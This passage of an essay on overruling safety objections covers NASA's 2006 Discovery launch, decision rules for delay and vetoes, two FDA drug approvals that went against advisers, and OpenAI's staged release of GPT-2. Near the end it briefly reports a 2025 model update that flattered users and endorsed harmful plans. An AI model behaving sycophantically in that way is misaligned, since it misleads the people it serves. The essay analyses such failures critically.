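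Wayne Hale, who managed the shuttle programme, put the ramps at the top of the risk chart because he thought the risk was too great for him to accept alone. The decision therefore went up to Griffin, who gave his reasons to reporters on 17 June. The transcript, NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006), records three main arguments:

- The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps. NASA had lost two shuttles, but neither because of the ramps, and its models predicted worse damage than the flights had shown.
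- Falling foam would not stop Discovery from reaching orbit. If an inspection there found serious damage, the crew could shelter on the space station for about 82 days, and a second shuttle, Atlantis, could launch within about 47 days of a call for rescue.
- The shuttles had to retire in 2010. A long delay would push flights into the last year or two, when the pressure to launch would be worse.

Griffin said he was risking the vehicle and the programme but not the crew. He said he would try to shut the programme down if NASA lost another shuttle.

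O'Connor and Scolese each crossed out the printed words of agreement on the flight certificate and wrote that they were "no go" because Discovery might be lost. Both added that they would not appeal. *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006) quotes the notes, in which Scolese explained that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter on the station. In their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006), O'Connor and Scolese said that NASA should redesign the ramps before flying but that the crew could return safely. Griffin had therefore answered their gravest possible worry, the loss of the crew, and they still disagreed only about whether to risk a shuttle.

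He also defended overrides in general. He said the chief engineer and the safety chief were responsible for judging this flight, while he had to consider the next four years as well. He argued that NASA wouldn't need an Administrator if it launched only when everybody agreed.

### What the safe landing proves

The landing, like the safe return of Artemis II, proves very little, so Griffin's decision has to be judged by what he knew in June.

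His argument from the flight record was only partly sound. By the 3/*n* rule for clean tests, 114 flights without a loss rule out loss rates above about 2.6 per cent per flight. At that rate, the chance of losing a shuttle in 17 more flights would be 36 per cent. So the record was evidence against "probable", if that means more likely than not, but it was compatible with the propulsion engineers' fear. Discovery's tank also differed slightly from earlier ones because NASA had removed a larger foam ramp that shielded nearby pipes and cables from the airflow.

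The rescue plan also had a weakness. NASA meant to keep the old ramps for the next few flights, so if a ramp fault had disabled Discovery, Atlantis would have launched with the same fault.

However, NASA had no better ramps to install. Its first redesign had done worse than the old ramps in the wind tunnel, and Hale hoped to start installing a new design on tanks in the autumn. Bill Gerstenmaier, who ran space operations, argued that NASA almost needed to fly to learn how the foam came off.

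Griffin was less convincing about the schedule. Harwood (2006) reports in *Griffin again defends launch decision on eve of liftoff* that Griffin said the day before the launch that he had decided strictly on the technical merits. But two weeks earlier he had told reporters that he wanted to avoid a rush before 2010. It was fine for him to consider the effect of a delay on the schedule, provided he said so.

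John Logsdon, a space policy expert, told the Los Angeles Times (*NASA Chief Betting on Safe Shuttle Liftoff*) that the dissenters "were doing their jobs" and that Griffin's decision was "rather courageous". Both the objections and the override were defensible. Scolese's vote did not hurt his career, and he became NASA's associate administrator the following year.

### Weighing harm against delay

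A decider can compare the two sides with a simple rule. Delay the launch if

*r* × *H* > *D*

where *r* is the probability of harm that the delay would avert, *H* is the cost of that harm and *D* is the cost of the delay. The first term is smaller than the whole risk unless the delay would remove the fault entirely. Waiting a week would have averted almost nothing for Discovery, because NASA had no new ramp to install.

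An invented example shows what an objection adds. Suppose that 2 per cent of a company's launches are bad, and that its testers object to 80 per cent of the bad launches and 20 per cent of the good ones. In 1,000 launches:

- the testers object to 16 of the 20 bad launches;
- they also object to 196 of the 980 good launches;
- the risk after an objection is therefore 16 ÷ 212, or about 7.5 per cent.

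A delay that would remove the fault is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 13 times as bad as the delay (1 ÷ 0.075). Before the testers spoke, the threshold was 50 times (1 ÷ 0.02). If they raise no objection, the risk falls to about 0.5 per cent and the threshold rises to nearly 200 times.

The testers in this example are wrong more than nine times out of ten when they object. Even so, if a delay costs $1 million and a bad launch does $20 million of harm, waiting after each objection saves an average of about $500,000. If a bad launch does only $10 million of harm, the manager should overrule them, and that decision is right even when the launch turns out badly.

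Companies rarely know these percentages, and outsiders can't work them out from the known cases because of selection bias. A delay may also catch only half of the faults, which would double the threshold from 13 to about 26. Even so, people who use the rule have to state their assumptions. An executive who thinks an objection is worthless has to claim that the testers object to good launches about as often as to bad ones, which the company could check against its own records.

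The answer also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the $20 million of harm falls mostly on users, and the company would pay only $5 million in compensation and lost business. Its expected loss is then about $380,000, less than the $1 million cost of waiting, so a manager who looks only at the company's accounts will launch. A developer mostly risks other people's health, money or computers, whereas Griffin's agency owned the shuttle he was risking.

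A low-risk launch can pass the test without a review, though the estimate of *r* is then only a guess. Microsoft's trial of GPT-4 in India may have passed this way, if Rosie Campbell was right that the risk was small.

### What five vetoes would cost

Giving every reviewer a veto would prevent these overrides, but it could also block many safe launches. If five independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10 per cent of safe launches, the chance that all five approve a safe launch is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the company would block 41 per cent of its safe launches.

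Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this problem for organisations in general. In their model, a hierarchy accepts a project only if every level approves it, just as a committee that has to be unanimous would. A "polyarchy" accepts a project if any one member approves it. Requiring more approvals makes an organisation accept fewer bad projects but reject more good ones.

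If each of the five reviewers also catches 80 per cent of bad launches, the results are as follows:

| Approvals needed | Safe launches blocked | Bad launches approved |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | Almost none | 67% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| Four of five | 8% | 0.7% |
| All five | 41% | 0.03% |

Raising the requirement from four approvals to five blocks a third of all safe launches and stops very few bad ones. If 2 per cent of proposed launches are bad, the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a bad launch does more than about 2,500 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Launching a model that could help someone start an epidemic might well do that much harm, but launching an irritating chatbot would not. Sah and Stiglitz likewise found that requiring more than a simple majority is best when the proposed projects are poor or dangerous and reviewers are more likely to pass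 a bad one than to reject a good one.

The figures depend on the reviewers making their mistakes independently. If all five read the same test report, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so the fifth reviewer will block fewer safe launches but also catch fewer bad ones.

Sah and Stiglitz also assumed that reviewers give only a yes or a no. Someone who can read the reasons may do better than any count of votes, as Griffin could when he saw that both no-go votes concerned the vehicle, not the crew. This is the best argument for letting someone overrule a reviewer, but it holds only if that person reads the reasons.

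### Two drugs approved against advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has twice overruled experts in well-known cases, and neither decision has a clear verdict.

Eteplirsen is a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that destroys muscle and usually kills patients before middle age. Its maker, Sarepta, hoped it would restore dystrophin, a protein patients lack. After 180 weeks of treatment, dystrophin had risen by an average of 0.93 per cent of the normal level. Ellis Unger, whose office reviewed the drug, thought patients would need about 10 per cent to benefit, according to BioPharma Dive. In April 2016 an advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug while it gathers more evidence. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve it anyway.

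She had told the committee that reviewers put most of their effort into not approving a drug that doesn't work. They gave little thought to rejecting a drug that does work, she said, although patients with a devastating disease suffer from that mistake. Her argument applies to any organisation that never blames cautious reviewers for what they stop, but it didn't show that this drug worked.

Unger appealed. According to *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), the agency's review board found that he had been able to make his case and that Woodcock's centre had considered the relevant evidence. But Woodcock acknowledged that she had been leaning towards approval as early as 2014, before Sarepta applied. The board could judge only the procedure, so it urged the FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, to examine the science himself or ask a panel of experts to do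 so.

Califf chose to "defer to Dr. Woodcock's judgment and authority", as Lincoln Daily News reported. He later explained that he didn't think a political appointee should be "delving into individual product decisions" (BioCentury, *Califf gives rationale for deferring Sarepta decision*, 2016). That is a respectable reason, but it meant that nobody above Woodcock ruled on the scientific objection in Unger's appeal.

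The approval depended on further research, but ten years after the override, Unger's question remains open. According to BioPharma Dive, the FDA required only a study of whether higher doses of eteplirsen work better, not one of whether the drug slows the disease. Two similar Sarepta drugs missed the main goal of their confirmatory trial in November 2025. Sarepta blamed the pandemic and asked for full approval of both, and the FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027, according to BioSpace's *Sarepta secures early 2027 FDA decision for Duchenne drugs*. In June 2026 the company still listed eteplirsen under accelerated approval (Sarepta Therapeutics, *Sarepta Announces FDA Acceptance of sNDAs for AMONDYS 45® and VYONDYS 53®*).

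The second drug, aducanumab, was for Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail, but in a later analysis one of them looked positive. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain. The FDA approved the drug the following June on different grounds. The drug cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, and the agency thought this was reasonably likely to help patients.

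Three of the advisers resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, largely limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling the drug and end the study meant to confirm a benefit, citing its priorities rather than safety or effectiveness. The commercial failure doesn't prove the advisers were right about the science. But the FDA overruled them using an argument it adopted after their vote, so they never had a chance to answer it.

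### GPT-2 and launches that can't be undone

OpenAI faced the opposite criticism in February 2019, when it announced its language model GPT-2 but withheld the largest version. The company feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others or write spam. It released the weights of a small version immediately and those of larger versions in May and August. Critics said OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to attract publicity and making it harder for other researchers to study the model. In August, two young computer scientists announced that they had built a copy of the largest version.

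OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. That GPT-2 looks harmless now doesn't show the nine-month delay was a mistake, just as Discovery's landing doesn't show that Griffin was right. A better criticism is that the delay prevented less harm once others could build the model. But the delay let OpenAI look for misuse of each version before releasing a stronger one.

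It had to do this beforehand because a developer can withdraw a hosted update but not published weights. The same objection may therefore justify delaying one and not the other. Suppose that a fault does $1 million of harm a day, and the risk after an objection is 7.5 per cent:

- A hosted update runs for four days before the company withdraws it. The expected harm is $300,000 (0.075 × $4 million).
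- Copies of published weights remain in use for 100 days. The expected harm is $7.5 million (0.075 × $100 million).

If a delay that would fix the fault costs $1 million, the company should launch the hosted update and hold back the weights.

Withdrawing a model helps only with gradual harm that somebody notices. It can't restore a life or return data that an agent has stolen, and it comes late for the slow harms that people fear from companion chatbots.

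### Conditions for a defensible override

Someone who overrules an objection can't guarantee that it is mistaken. They can make the decision easier to check and a wrong decision less costly, by meeting five conditions:

1. They answer the specific worry, and the objector can reply.
2. They write down their reasons before the launch, so that nobody can improve them later.
3. The decision has a named owner, who must explain it to somebody with the power to reverse it or dismiss them.
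4. The developer can undo the launch or limit the damage.
5. Someone watches for the harm the objector described, and the company has decided in advance what result would end the launch.

Griffin came close to meeting all of them. NASA planned to film the tank during the first two minutes of flight to record any foam coming off, then to inspect the shuttle in orbit. The eteplirsen decision had written reasons and a named decision-maker, but the follow-up study did not test the reviewers' main doubt.

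OpenAI did much worse with its April 2025 GPT-4o update. By its own account, the company launched the update without finding out why testers were uneasy, so it had no specific concern to answer. It has not published any reasons written before the launch or named the person who made the decision. It could reverse the launch and it monitored early use, but it had no test for sycophancy and no known threshold for withdrawing the update. A short note would have helped a lot, for example: "Two testers find the tone wrong. We will read a sample of conversations about personal problems each day, and withdraw the update if the model endorses harmful plans more often than the old one."

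The executives who reportedly refused better monitoring of OpenAI's model tests in 2026 had a weaker case. They reportedly cited the release date, which is a reason to avoid delay but has no bearing on how risky the tests were. OpenAI could stop the tests, but that wouldn't undo a break-in at another company. And because the employees were asking for monitoring, the executives couldn't refuse and still claim that someone would be watching in case the employees were right.
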